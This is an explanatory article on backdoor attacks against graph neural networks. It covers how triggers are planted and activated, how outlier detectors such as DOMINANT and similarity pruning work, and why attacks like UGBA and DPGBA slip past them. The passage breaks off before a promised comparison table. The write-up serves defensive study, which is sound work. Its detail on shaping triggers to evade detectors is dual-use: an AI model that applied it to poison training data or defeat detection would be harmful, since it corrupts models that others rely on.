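# In-distribution and out-of-distribution backdoor triggers in graph learning, and why feature-anomaly detectors miss the first kind

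## Backdoors in graph learning and what "in distribution" means

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data with links between items, such as papers that cite each other, users who follow each other, or bank accounts that send each other money. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in the model during training. The attacker adds small groups of extra nodes, called triggers, to a few places in the training data and gives the neighbouring nodes a false label. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but assigns any node that carries a trigger to a class the attacker chose.

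Early learned triggers had feature values far from those of ordinary nodes, and outlier detection could often remove them. Later triggers look ordinary, so the same detectors miss them. Researchers call a trigger with improbable features out-of-distribution (OOD) and one with typical features in-distribution (ID). The second label is ambiguous because "typical" depends on what a node is compared with and who makes the comparison.

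### Graphs and message passing

An attributed graph consists of nodes, edges between some pairs of nodes, and a feature vector (a list of numbers) for each node. In a citation network, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the feature vector records which words the paper uses. The task throughout is node classification. Some papers are labeled with their research area, and the model has to predict the labels of the others.

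A GNN does this by message passing. It repeatedly replaces each node's representation with a combination of that node's representation and those of its neighbours. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, write the step as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{ENC}\Big(\text{AGGR}\big(\{\,h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}\,\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the representation of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its feature vector, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGR pools the representations regardless of their order, for example by averaging, and ENC is a learned transformation. After two rounds, a node's representation depends on everything within two links of it.

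Some arithmetic shows why this matters for security. Take a paper with four neighbours and let AGGR be a plain average. The paper and its neighbours each contribute one fifth. If someone links one new node to the paper, that node contributes one sixth of the new average. If someone links three, together they contribute three eighths. Nobody has touched the paper's own text, yet more than a third of the model's input about it now comes from a stranger. (Real GNNs often weight neighbours by how many links they have, or learn the weights, so the exact fractions differ.)

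### How an attacker plants and activates a backdoor

Before training, the attacker picks a small set of training nodes, called victim nodes, attaches a trigger to each and labels them all as the target class. A trigger here is a group of up to three added nodes with their own features and, usually, edges between them. When someone trains a GNN on the altered graph, fitting the false labels pushes the model to associate triggers with the target class.

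In the second stage, after training, the attacker attaches a trigger to a node the model has never seen, and the model assigns that node to the target class. Most of the recent attacks tailor the trigger to each victim node rather than reusing the same one.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate the assumptions with a social network that trains a model to spot malicious users and gets many of its labels from user reports. An attacker can supply labels by filing false reports and triggers by linking fake accounts to real ones. The attacker cannot easily edit genuine users' profiles or the links between those users, which is one reason most attacks in this literature add nodes. Pan and Chen, however, also study an attack that writes its trigger into the features of existing nodes and leaves the edges alone.

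The number of edges connecting a trigger to its victim can also vary. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the same attack learned to attach its three-node trigger by a single edge on one dataset and by three edges, one to each trigger node, on another. In the averaging example above, the trigger's share of the first-round average would be one sixth with one edge and three eighths with three.

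### What the attacker and the defender know

In the usual threat model, the attacker has the whole training graph but doesn't know the architecture or parameters of the model that will later be trained on it. Pan and Chen call this a gray-box setting. The attacker therefore develops triggers against a stand-in model and relies on them working on the real one. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, tested this for their own attack with one standard architecture as the stand-in, and the attack worked on all three architectures they tried.

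The attacker also has a budget that limits the number of victim nodes and the size of each trigger, because an attack that changed much of the graph would not be hidden.

The defender receives the poisoned graph and has to train a usable classifier on it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, assume that the defender doesn't know which nodes are victims or which class is the target. Yang and colleagues also assume that the defender doesn't know which nodes are triggers. After training, the defender has to handle a new graph in which some nodes may carry triggers.

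The defender in this setting has no clean copy of the data. A detector that learns what normal nodes look like must learn from a graph that already contains triggers, which is possible only because clean nodes far outnumber those with triggers. Human inspection doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues point out that people can often spot a mislabelled photograph by looking at it, but can seldom tell a node's true class from its features and links.

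### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers evaluate nearly every experiment in this field with two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test nodes that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, because a model that fails on ordinary inputs attracts attention. A defender wants a low ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

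Yang and colleagues compute ASR only over nodes whose true class is not the target class. This is sensible because, if the target class is physics, a physics paper classified as "physics" doesn't show that the attack worked.

A model with no backdoor can still have an ASR well above zero. Zhang and colleagues removed the triggers from the training data, trained an ordinary two-layer GNN on the clean graph, and then attached in-distribution triggers to the test nodes. The model still assigned 34.72% of the nodes to the target class on Cora, where guessing uniformly among seven classes would give 14.29%, and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, where guessing among 40 classes would give 2.5%. They attribute this to the triggers' resemblance to the normal neighbours of target-class nodes. A GNN classifies a node partly by its neighbours, so it responds to that resemblance even if it has never seen a trigger.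 An ASR of 30% on Cora after a defence may therefore mean that the backdoor is gone and only this ordinary sensitivity remains. The comparison covers one attack on two datasets, so the figures are only a rough baseline.

### Datasets, splits and budgets

Most experiments use the same four public datasets. Three are citation networks. The fourth is Flickr, where each node is an image and an edge joins two images that share something, such as a location, a gallery or a commenting user.

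| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features of a node | Accuracy with no attack | Usual victim nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | about 1,400 binary entries, one per dictionary word | 83.9% | 10 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 weighted word counts | 85.1% | 40 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 7 | 500-entry bag of words | 46.0% | 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 numbers, an average of word embeddings | 65.9% | 565 |

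The figures come from Zhang and Dai, and the accuracies are averages over their three architectures. Yang and colleagues list about twice as many edges for the three citation networks, presumably because they count each edge once in each direction. Normal accuracy varies by dataset, so a clean accuracy of 45% would be fine on Flickr but would indicate a ruined model on Cora.

A typical feature vector looks different in each dataset. In Cora, each entry is 1 if the paper contains a particular word and 0 if it does not, so a normal vector is mostly zeros with some ones. PubMed uses TF-IDF weights, which are large for words that are frequent in the paper but rare in the others. OGB-arxiv uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for words used in similar contexts, and averages them over the paper's title and abstract. An entry of 0.4 is unremarkable in an averaged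 embedding but impossible in Cora's original binary data.

Dai and colleagues set out the evaluation procedure that later papers follow. They hold back a random 20% of the nodes and train on the graph formed by the other 80%. They then add triggers to half of the held-back nodes to measure the ASR, and leave the other half clean to measure clean accuracy. The split is inductive, meaning that the test nodes are absent during training, as when a social network classifies users who joined after it trained its model. On Cora each half contains about 270 papers, so a single paper changes the ASR or clean accuracy by more than a third of a percentage point.

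The usual budgets are small, at roughly 2% to 5% of the labeled training pool on all four datasets. I compare them with that pool because the victims add false labels to it. Only about a tenth of the nodes carry training labels, so the budgets are a much smaller share of the whole graph. Ten victims among 2,708 papers, for example, is about one in three hundred.

Budgets also vary between papers, which complicates comparisons. Zhang and Dai use 10, 40, 160 and 565 victims, in the order of the table, as do Yang and colleagues. Dai and colleagues originally used 10, 40, 80 and 160. Zhang and colleagues use 40 on Cora and 160 on PubMed, four times the usual number, as do Pan and Chen. All of them limit a trigger to three nodes. With 40 victims on Cora, an attacker can add up to 120 trigger nodes to a training graph of about 2,170 papers, making up about 5% of the enlarged graph. The usual outlier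 defence deletes the 3% of nodes with the highest anomaly scores, so at that budget it could not delete every trigger node even if its ranking were perfect.

### Marginal, conditional and joint distributions

Calling a node's features typical means comparing them with some distribution, and a graph has at least three that could be used.

The marginal distribution, $p(x_v)$, describes how feature vectors are distributed over all nodes, regardless of how the nodes are connected. In a citation graph, one could estimate it from the papers' features without using the citations.

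The conditional distribution, $p(x_v \mid x_{N(v)})$, describes how a node's features are distributed given the features of its neighbours. In a citation graph, it describes what sort of paper to expect given the papers linked to it by citations.

The joint distribution, $p(x_v, x_{N(v)})$, describes how often a node's features and its neighbours' features occur together. It equals the conditional probability of the node's features given its neighbours' features, multiplied by the probability of the neighbours' features. It extends to any group of nodes, including the two or three nodes of a trigger.

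Suppose a citation graph has 100 papers, 50 in physics and 50 in biology. For simplicity, every physics paper has the same word vector, with "quantum" and "energy", and every biology paper has another, with "cell" and "protein". Papers mostly cite their own field. Fifty papers have only physics neighbours. Of these, 49 are physics papers and one is a biology paper, perhaps a study that borrowed a technique from optics.

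Half the papers in the graph have the same word vector as that one biology paper, so the vector's marginal probability is 0.5 and inspecting word vectors alone could not single the paper out. But the vector is rare given the paper's neighbours. Only one in 50 papers surrounded by physics papers has it, a conditional probability of 0.02. The joint probability of a biology vector and all-physics neighbours is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01.

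If we replace the biology paper's vector with one in which "cell" has the value 40 and every other entry is negative, the new vector is improbable under the marginal distribution whatever its neighbours are, because no paper in the graph has one like it. A vector with low marginal probability also has low joint probability with any set of neighbours, but a common vector can still be rare in combination with its neighbours, as with the unaltered biology paper.

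How well a node's neighbours predict its features depends on the graph. In their mathematical analysis, Zhang and colleagues assume that a node's features follow a distribution set by its class. If linked nodes also tend to share a class, a node's neighbours are a good guide to its features. They are a worse guide when links cross freely between classes, and features that look unusual given the neighbours are then only weak evidence of a trigger. Even in the simple example, the unusual paper was legitimate. Real citation networks contain interdisciplinary work, and a test that flags every unusual neighbour will flag those papers along with the triggers.

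### Two senses of "in distribution"

In the statistical sense, a trigger is in-distribution if its features are probable under the distribution that produced the clean nodes. This depends on the trigger and the data, whether or not anyone measures it. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies which distribution they mean.

The experimental literature uses something more practical. Zhang and Dai define the constraint on a trigger $g_i$ as

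$$f_o(g_i) < \tau$$

where $f_o$ is an outlier detector trained on the poisoned graph, $f_o(g_i)$ is the anomaly score it gives the trigger, and $\tau$ is a threshold. They set the threshold so that 3% of the nodes score above it. A trigger that scores below it counts as in-distribution.

The working definition is easy to check, whereas the statistical one requires the true distribution of 128-dimensional paper embeddings, which nobody knows. But under the working definition, the label depends on the detector. A detector that uses only word vectors would give the stray biology paper a low score, making it in-distribution. The same paper would be out-of-distribution for a detector that compares each paper with its neighbours, because it would get a high score.

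The label also depends on the threshold. A trigger node whose score just puts it in the top 4% counts as in-distribution at a 3% cut-off but not at a 5% cut-off. And because the rule always flags a fixed share of nodes, it would flag about 65 genuine papers even in a clean Cora training graph.

Zhang and Dai use both senses of "in distribution". Their criticism of earlier triggers concerns the marginal distribution: the triggers' feature vectors are easy to tell apart from those of clean nodes, which they illustrate with a plot of the features alone. But when they test whether a trigger is in-distribution, they rely on the score of a detector that uses features and edges together. A low score from that detector does not establish that the trigger is probable given its neighbours, because the detector may miss a mismatch between them.

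## What feature-anomaly detectors measure

Zhang and Dai's working definition uses DOMINANT, a detector that Ding, Li and colleagues introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Attributed Networks* (2019). It compresses each node's features and links into a short list of numbers, reconstructs the originals from that list, and scores the node by the size of the error. The other common defence, similarity pruning, involves no training and deletes edges between nodes whose features differ too much. Because DOMINANT measures reconstruction error and pruning measures feature differences between linked nodes, a trigger can be extreme on one measure and normal on the other.

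### How DOMINANT scores a node

DOMINANT is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a much shorter description, or code. It has an encoder and two decoders.

The encoder is a stack of graph convolutions, a standard kind of message-passing layer. It gives every node $i$ a code $z_i$. One decoder turns the codes back into feature vectors, using another graph convolution. The other predicts the edges. For each pair of nodes, it multiplies the two codes entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

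$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$$

A value near 1 is a prediction that the two nodes share an edge. The anomaly score combines the errors of both decoders:

$$\text{score}(v_i) = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert_2 + \alpha\,\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's real feature vector and $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction. The list $a_i$ has a 1 for every node that $v_i$ links to and a 0 for every other node, and $\hat{a}_i$ contains the predicted entries. The double bars denote straight-line distance. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much features count relative to edges. Training minimizes the sum of the squares of these errors over all nodes.

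Suppose a node has features (1, 0, 1, 0) and the decoder returns (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The feature error is the square root of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01, or about 0.26. If the edge error is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the score is about 0.33. A second node has the same edge error but features ten times as large, (10, 0, 10, 0). Even if the decoder's output scales to match, at (9, 1, 8, 1), the feature error is ten times as large and the score rises to about 1.5. If the decoder instead returns ordinary-sized values such as (1, 0, 1, 0), the feature error is 12.7 and the score is 6.6. Large feature values therefore tend to produce high scores even when their proportions are normal.

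The choice of $\alpha$ matters because the two errors are on different scales. In Cora, each paper's edge list has 2,708 entries, one for every paper in the dataset, and its feature vector has about 1,400. A defender has no labeled outliers for tuning $\alpha$. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2022), who benchmarked 14 outlier detectors in *BOND*, suggest that fixed weights are one reason these detectors struggle to find unusual features and unusual links at the same time.

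The score only ranks nodes, so the defender also has to choose a threshold for removing them. Zhang and Dai remove the highest-scoring 3% of nodes before training the classifier, then use the same detector and threshold to delete nodes from the test graph. A trigger therefore has to pass the detector before training to plant the backdoor, and again at test time to activate it. PyGOD's open-source implementation of *DOMINANT* assumes by default that 10% of nodes are outliers, which would flag about 217 papers in Cora's training graph, compared with 65 at 3%.

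The cut is also one-sided. It removes nodes with unusually high errors and never removes a node because its error is unusually low.

### Why an autoencoder reproduces common patterns best

PyGOD's default code has 64 numbers per node, too few to store Cora's roughly 1,400 feature entries per node separately. It is enough only if the entries are related, for instance because papers that contain "quantum" often contain "energy" too. The network can then store the relationship once, in its parameters, and use the code to record how strongly it applies to each paper. A paper with an odd mixture of words doesn't follow such relationships, so its features can't be compressed this way. *One-Class Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection in Attributed Networks* (2020) describes the underlying assumption as anomalies being incompressible.

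Training also favours common patterns, because it minimizes the total error. Suppose an autoencoder ignores edges, uses only linear arithmetic and compresses each node's features to one number. Of 100 nodes, 97 have features (1, 0, 1, 0) and three have (0, 1, 0, 1). The one number can record how much of a single pattern a node contains, so the other pattern is lost. If the autoencoder keeps the common pattern, it makes a squared error of 2 on each of the three rare nodes, for a total of 6. Keeping the rare pattern would give the same error on each of the other 97, for a total of 194. Training therefore keeps the common pattern, and only the rare nodes get high scores.

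Message passing adds another source of error. If the biology paper in the earlier example has four neighbours, all physics papers, four fifths of its first-round average describes physics, so the decoder tends to return physics words and the error is large. Averaging changes little for a physics paper among physics papers. *Revisiting Graph Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) makes the same point more generally, stating that normal nodes tend to agree with their neighbours, which makes them easier to recover. DOMINANT can therefore respond to a mismatch between a node and its neighbours, but only indirectly, because it never compares the two and the node's own features are part of the average.

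An autoencoder detector works best when its training data are clean, because on a poisoned graph the triggers help determine what it learns to reproduce. For example, if the features of the three rare nodes are multiplied by ten, to (0, 10, 0, 10), failing to reproduce them adds 200 each to the total error, or 600 for all three, while failing to reproduce the 97 ordinary nodes still adds only 194. The network now minimizes its error by reproducing the outliers perfectly and making all its errors on the ordinary nodes, so a defender who deletes the highest-scoring nodes deletes ordinary ones. A longer code doesn't necessarily help, because with two numbers per node the network could reproduce both patterns perfectly, and every node would score zero.

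Real detectors are nonlinear and have longer codes, so the change may be less abrupt. Triggers are also scarce, at no more than 30 nodes under the usual Cora budget. Zhang and Dai trained DOMINANT on poisoned graphs, and it still removed the extreme triggers of two early attacks, so the outliers evidently did not dominate the code in those experiments. But the example shows that a larger outlier isn't necessarily easier to detect. Detection depends on the code being too short to store the trigger pattern and on the triggers not dominating the total error.

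### Five variations on the same idea

Liu and colleagues describe five other detectors that still use reconstruction error but change how they compute it or what they combine it with.

- **DONE** has separate autoencoders for features and edges, built from ordinary neural-network layers instead of graph convolutions. It learns the codes and the outlier scores together.
- **AdONE** adds a discriminator to DONE. This is a network that learns to tell a node's feature code from its edge code, and training against it is meant to bring the two codes into line.
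- **AnomalyDAE** also has two autoencoders, but its edge encoder takes features as input and its feature decoder uses both codes. Fan, Zhang and Li (2020) designed it to capture interactions between features and edges. It uses attention, which means that it learns how much weight to give each neighbour.
- **GAAN** trains a generator to produce fake data and a discriminator to recognize whether two linked nodes come from the real graph. The score combines a node's reconstruction error with the discriminator's confidence that the node is real.
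- **CONAD** makes altered copies of the graph that contain known kinds of outliers and uses them to train its encoder by comparison with the original. It then scores nodes with two decoders, as DOMINANT does.

Because the detectors share this component, they are not independent tests. If a trigger has a low reconstruction error under DOMINANT, a low score from CONAD adds less evidence than a low score from an unrelated method would.

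### Similarity pruning tests direction and ignores size

Similarity pruning, or Prune, works on edges. For each pair of linked nodes, it computes the cosine similarity of their feature vectors,

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u \rVert_2 \, \lVert x_v \rVert_2}$$

and deletes the edge if the result is too low. The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only the angle between them is left. Two vectors in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and two with no overlapping entries have a cosine of 0.

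Suppose a victim node has features (1, 0, 1, 0) and the trigger node attached to it has (10, 0, 10, 0). Their dot product is 20, and the product of their lengths, $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{200}$, is also 20, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. This is the highest possible value, so Prune keeps the edge, even though the squared distance between the two vectors is 9² + 9² = 162.

The victim's cosine with an ordinary node that has features (0, 1, 0, 1) is 0, so Prune deletes the edge between them, although their squared distance is only 4. A distance test and a cosine test would rank these two neighbours in opposite orders. Zhang and Dai identify this difference between the two measures as the weakness in an earlier attack, which made its triggers similar to their victims in direction but did not constrain the size of the triggers' features.

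Prune deletes edges rather than nodes, so if a trigger connects to its victim by three edges, Prune has to remove all three to cut the trigger off completely. The trigger nodes remain in the graph, but message passing can no longer carry their features to the victim through those edges. Prune also checks each edge separately, so it cannot detect whether a node's neighbours are unusual as a group.

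### How well the detectors find outliers

Liu and colleagues created BOND, the main benchmark for these methods. They measured performance mostly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal node. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. They ran each method 20 times with different settings and averaged the results, because a user without labeled outliers wouldn't know which settings to choose.

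They first added artificial outliers to three datasets. DOMINANT's average AUC was 82.7% on Cora, 81.3% on a graph of Amazon products and 78.0% on Flickr. But those averages combine two kinds of outlier. "Structural" outliers were groups of nodes that the researchers linked densely together, and "contextual" outliers were nodes whose features they replaced to clash with their surroundings.

On Cora, DOMINANT scored 93.0% on structural outliers and 71.9% on contextual ones. Most of its success on structural outliers comes from its edge decoder, since a similar graph autoencoder without one scored 52.5%, barely better than guessing. This result may not carry over to triggers, because the artificial groups on Cora had ten nodes and about 36 internal edges each, while a three-node trigger has at most three internal edges.

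An autoencoder that uses only node features scored 88.9% on contextual outliers in Cora, 94.4% in Flickr and 98.6% in Amazon, well above DOMINANT on all three. These scores are surprising because Liu and colleagues made each outlier by replacing a node's features with an exact copy of another node's. Every copied vector already occurred in the data, so a detector that ignores edges should have had little basis for identifying the outliers.

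The likely explanation is the length of the feature vectors. For each node, the researchers drew several candidates at random and copied the one whose features were furthest from the node's own. Long vectors tend to be far from everything, so this procedure favours them. If it always picked the longest candidate, and the detector ranked nodes purely by length, the expected AUC would be $q/(q+1)$, where $q$ is the number of candidates, because that is the probability that the longest of $q$ random vectors is longer than one more random vector. The researchers used 10 candidates on Cora, 20 on Flickr and 70 on Amazon, for which the formula gives 90.9%, 95.2% and 98.6%, close to the actual results. Liu and colleagues do not draw this inference, which is based on their published settings, but it suggests that a high score on contextual outliers is weak evidence that a detector notices when a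 node's features don't fit with its neighbours'.

Six other datasets contained outliers that the researchers had not added. The last column shows the share of these outliers that DOMINANT ranked in its top k nodes, where k is the number of outliers in the dataset. Random ranking would give, on average, a share equal to the outliers' share of all nodes.

| Dataset | Outliers | Share of nodes | DOMINANT's AUC | Best average AUC of any method | Outliers DOMINANT found at the top |
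|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | users with suspicious activity | 10.3% | 85.0% | 98.9% | 19.7% |
| Reddit | banned users | 3.3% | 56.0% | 57.2% | 0.9% |
| Disney | films that student raters marked as outliers | 4.8% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 3.3% |
| Books | books with a particular user tag | 2.0% | 50.1% | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| Enron | addresses that sent spam | 0.04% | 73.1% | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| DGraph | borrowers with overdue loans | 0.4% | ran out of memory | 60.9% | – |

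On Reddit, Disney and Books, the top of DOMINANT's ranking contained fewer outliers than expected from a random ranking. Disney has only six outliers and Enron five, so the results on those two datasets are weak evidence. AUC can mislead a defender who plans to delete the top few percent of nodes. On Weibo, DOMINANT had a respectable AUC of 85%, but it missed four fifths of the outliers when it could flag as many nodes as there were outliers.

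Weibo was the easiest dataset because its outliers had the properties that these methods look for. Their average feature similarity to their neighbours was 0.004, compared with 0.993 for normal users, and they formed denser groups. On Reddit and DGraph, outliers and normal nodes were alike in both respects. Methods trained on labeled outliers did better on these two datasets. The best reached 74.6% on Reddit, compared with 60.4% for the best single run of any unsupervised method. A banned user may have broken a rule without having unusual features or links, and tuning cannot make reconstruction error measure rule-breaking.

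These figures show that "outlier" covers several properties, and that a detector finds only outliers with the properties it measures. They don't predict how often a detector will catch a trigger, because banned users and overdue borrowers aren't triggers.

*Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) still calls the performance of reconstruction-based detectors sub-optimal, because reconstruction is a generic training objective not designed for finding anomalies. It also calls them unsuitable for large graphs, because they need the full feature and adjacency matrices. On OGB-arxiv, a complete matrix of predicted edges would have about 29 billion entries and take up roughly 115 gigabytes at four bytes each, so in practice a defender has to process such a graph in pieces. BOND is still used as a reference, and the *Layer 1* documentation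 for PyOD, another outlier-detection library, uses BOND's rankings for the graph detectors PyOD offers.

### What each test uses

The table compares the tests by the information each one uses. None of them uses class labels, so the false label on a victim node cannot raise its anomaly score or cause Prune to delete one of its edges.

| Test | Feature size | Feature direction | Neighbours' features | Edge pattern | Class labels |
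|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-only autoencoder | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| DOMINANT, CONAD | yes | yes | yes, averaged into the code | yes | no |
| DONE, AdONE | yes | yes | indirectly, through directly linked nodes | yes | no |
| AnomalyDAE | yes | yes | yes, with learned weights | yes | no |
| GAAN | yes | yes | indirectly, through linked pairs | yes | no |
| Prune | no | yes | yes, one neighbour at a time | no, edges only determine which pairs to compare | no |

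## Out-of-distribution triggers and how they are caught

Three attacks, SBA, GTA and UGBA, dominate the early work on backdoors in node classification. SBA attaches one random trigger to every victim node, while GTA and UGBA train a neural network to produce a different trigger for each victim. In 2024, Zhang and Dai found that outlier removal stopped both learned attacks completely. Two papers from 2026 repeated the test and found that removal still worked on the two large graphs but often failed on the two small ones.

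### SBA: one random trigger for every victim

Zaixi Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced SBA in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2021). Yang and colleagues describe the edges of its trigger as coming from the Erdős–Rényi model, in which each possible edge appears independently with the same probability. Triggers are usually limited to three nodes, so they can have only four shapes, with zero, one, two or three internal edges. Ordinary graphs contain many groups of each shape, so whatever makes a three-node trigger recognizable has to come mainly from its features.

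Zhang and Dai tested two versions of SBA, SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen, and describe its triggers as based on the mean and standard deviation of the clean data. For example, if a word has an average weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly all values drawn from a bell curve with that mean and spread lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Each entry is then ordinary by itself, but the combination may still be odd if the attacker draws the entries separately, because that ignores that some words tend to occur together.

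SBA was weak in their experiments. Without a defence, both versions had an average ASR of 34% to 45% on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv, and 0% on Flickr. PubMed has three classes, so uniform guessing would give 33%, and SBA may have had no effect there. It clearly had some effect on OGB-arxiv, where guessing would give only 2.5%.

### GTA: a learned trigger for each victim

Xi, Pang and colleagues introduced GTA in *Graph Backdoor* (2021). The attacker trains a neural network, called a generator, to produce a trigger tailored to each victim instead of drawing one at random. During training, the attacker adjusts the generator's parameters to make a stand-in classifier more likely to assign triggered nodes to the target class. As Yang and colleagues point out, GTA trains the generator only for attack success, with no constraint on how easy its triggers are to detect.

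This makes the attack much stronger. Without a defence, GTA's average ASR was between 88% and 100% on every dataset in the main results of all three papers. Zhang and Dai's average for Flickr includes one architecture on which GTA reached only 66%.

Similarity pruning catches many of these triggers because GTA is not trained to make trigger nodes resemble their victims. Pan and Chen found that pruning reduced GTA's ASR from 99.8% to 20.6% on Cora, from 97.4% to 21.9% on PubMed, and to almost zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Yang and colleagues found that pruning reduced it to 0% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but left it at 58.4% on Cora and 74.4% on PubMed.

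### UGBA: matching the victim's direction

Dai and colleagues designed UGBA in 2023 to survive pruning. It trains a generator as GTA does, but adds a term that increases the cosine similarity between the trigger nodes' features and the victim's. It also chooses victims differently, by clustering the training nodes and picking representative ones, so that a small budget covers more of the variety in the graph.

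The similarity term works as Dai and colleagues intended. After pruning, UGBA's attack success rate was still at least 92.7% on every dataset in Pan and Chen's experiments and at least 91.8% in those of Yang and colleagues.

But cosine similarity ignores size, so large features can weaken the constraint by amplifying small differences in direction. Suppose a victim has features (1, 0), and a high second feature is typical of the target class. A trigger node with features (1, 0.2) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the victim and adds very little of the second feature. Multiplying the trigger's features by 20 gives (20, 4), which has the same cosine similarity but adds 20 times as much of the second feature.

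### Why unconstrained generators produce extreme values

A trigger node has to shift the combination of the victim's features with those of its neighbours to change the prediction. For example, suppose this combination is a plain average, and a node and its two neighbours all have the value 0.2 for a single feature. Adding a trigger node with the value 0.4 raises the average from 0.2 to 0.25, whereas adding one with the value 5 raises it to 1.4, a shift 24 times as large.

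More generally, if $n$ nodes have an average of $m$, adding a trigger node with the value $t$ changes the average to

$$m + \frac{t - m}{n + 1}$$

Suppose the model assigns the node to the target class once the average reaches 1. With three original nodes, the trigger needs a value of 3.4, and with ten it needs 9. Victims with many neighbours therefore require more extreme triggers or more trigger nodes. Adding more nodes at 0.4 would never be enough, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

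Real classifiers use many features at once, but Pan and Chen show that similar reasoning applies to a simplified GNN with no nonlinear steps. The model computes a score for each class by multiplying the node's final representation by a list of weights for that class. For a small change $\Delta h_v$ in the representation of victim $v$ to make the target class more likely, it must satisfy

$$\langle w_t - \bar{w}_v,\ \Delta h_v \rangle > 0$$

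Here $w_t$ contains the target class's weights, and $\bar{w}_v$ is the average of all the classes' weights, with each class counted in proportion to its current predicted probability. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The trigger has to move the representation in a direction that raises the target class's score more than it raises the probability-weighted average score. In this linear model, doubling a trigger node's features doubles its contribution to the representation, so once the generator has found a useful direction, larger feature values move the victim's representation further along it.

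A slightly stronger push also always lowers the standard training loss a little, because the loss never quite reaches zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the stand-in classifier gives the target class. It is about 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. GTA's objective has no term to counter this, and UGBA's constrains only the direction of the push, not its strength.

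In Zhang and Dai's plot of PubMed features compressed to two dimensions, the triggers of both attacks lie far from the clean nodes. Cora's original features are binary, so a defender might not need an autoencoder to notice a value of 5.

### Are outlier triggers also easier to learn?

Zhang and Dai offer another reason for the drift. They claim that a model memorizes outlier triggers, or associates them with the target class, more easily than typical ones, and that an unconstrained generator exploits this. Their explanation concerns how the model learns, while the averaging argument concerns only how far a trigger moves the model's input.

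Their evidence is indirect. Their own attack, DPGBA, constrains trigger features to keep them in-distribution. When they removed this constraint, the ASR without a defence stayed about the same, but outlier removal eliminated almost all of the triggers. They report that a stronger constraint made the attack less successful on Flickr when there was no defence. These results show that an unconstrained generator tends to produce outliers and that requiring typical features can make the attack less successful. Neither result shows that outliers are easier to learn, because the constraint limits the size of the features as well as how unusual they are.

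Experiments with ABL bear on the claim more directly. ABL is a defence from image classification that looks for training examples the model learns unusually fast and then trains the model to forget them. If models learn outlier triggers faster, ABL should work better against GTA and UGBA than against DPGBA. In Pan and Chen's experiments, it did so on three datasets:

| ASR after ABL | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
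|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 31.4% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 45.2% |
| UGBA | 55.1% | 28.8% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| DPGBA | 96.9% | 99.7% | 94.8% | 50.7% |

On OGB-arxiv, however, ABL worked better against DPGBA than against UGBA. These results also don't separate the effect of size from that of rarity, since a model may learn a large signal quickly just because it is large. A cleaner experiment would use typical and unusual triggers with features of the same size and count how many rounds of training the model needs to learn each. Without that test, the claim is plausible but weakly supported. The averaging effect is enough to explain why generators produce extreme values.

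### The 2024 test

Zhang and Dai first tested outlier removal on PubMed, using DOMINANT with a 3% cut-off. The attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 0% for GTA and from 92.3% to 0% for UGBA. It hardly changed for SBA-Samp (30.4% to 29.6%) and SBA-Gen (32.0% to 31.7%). Clean accuracy stayed at about 85% throughout.

When the test was extended to all four datasets and three GNN architectures, GTA and UGBA fell to 0% every time, while SBA never lost more than about two percentage points. SBA's triggers were typical enough to pass the detector, but the attack was still weak, so typical features alone don't make an attack strong. SBA also lacks a trained generator, and these results don't show how much of its weakness comes from that.

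Zhang and Dai report an ASR of 0% with no variation between runs, which is suspiciously exact. An unattacked model misclassifies about 15% of PubMed nodes. If it spread its errors evenly over the two wrong classes, it would assign about 7% of nodes from other classes to the target class, even after the detector had removed every trigger. Zhang and Dai may have counted an attack as a failure whenever the detector removed its trigger, without checking the model's predictions. If so, the detector caught every trigger, which still supports their conclusion, but their figures are hard to compare with an ASR based on those predictions.

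### Two later tests disagree on small graphs

Yang and colleagues used outlier removal as a baseline when they tested their defence, PRAETORIAN, and Pan and Chen did the same for theirs, CoGBD. The table shows the ASR before and after removal in all three papers. Zhang and Dai's figures are averages over three architectures, so their PubMed values before removal differ slightly from those above.

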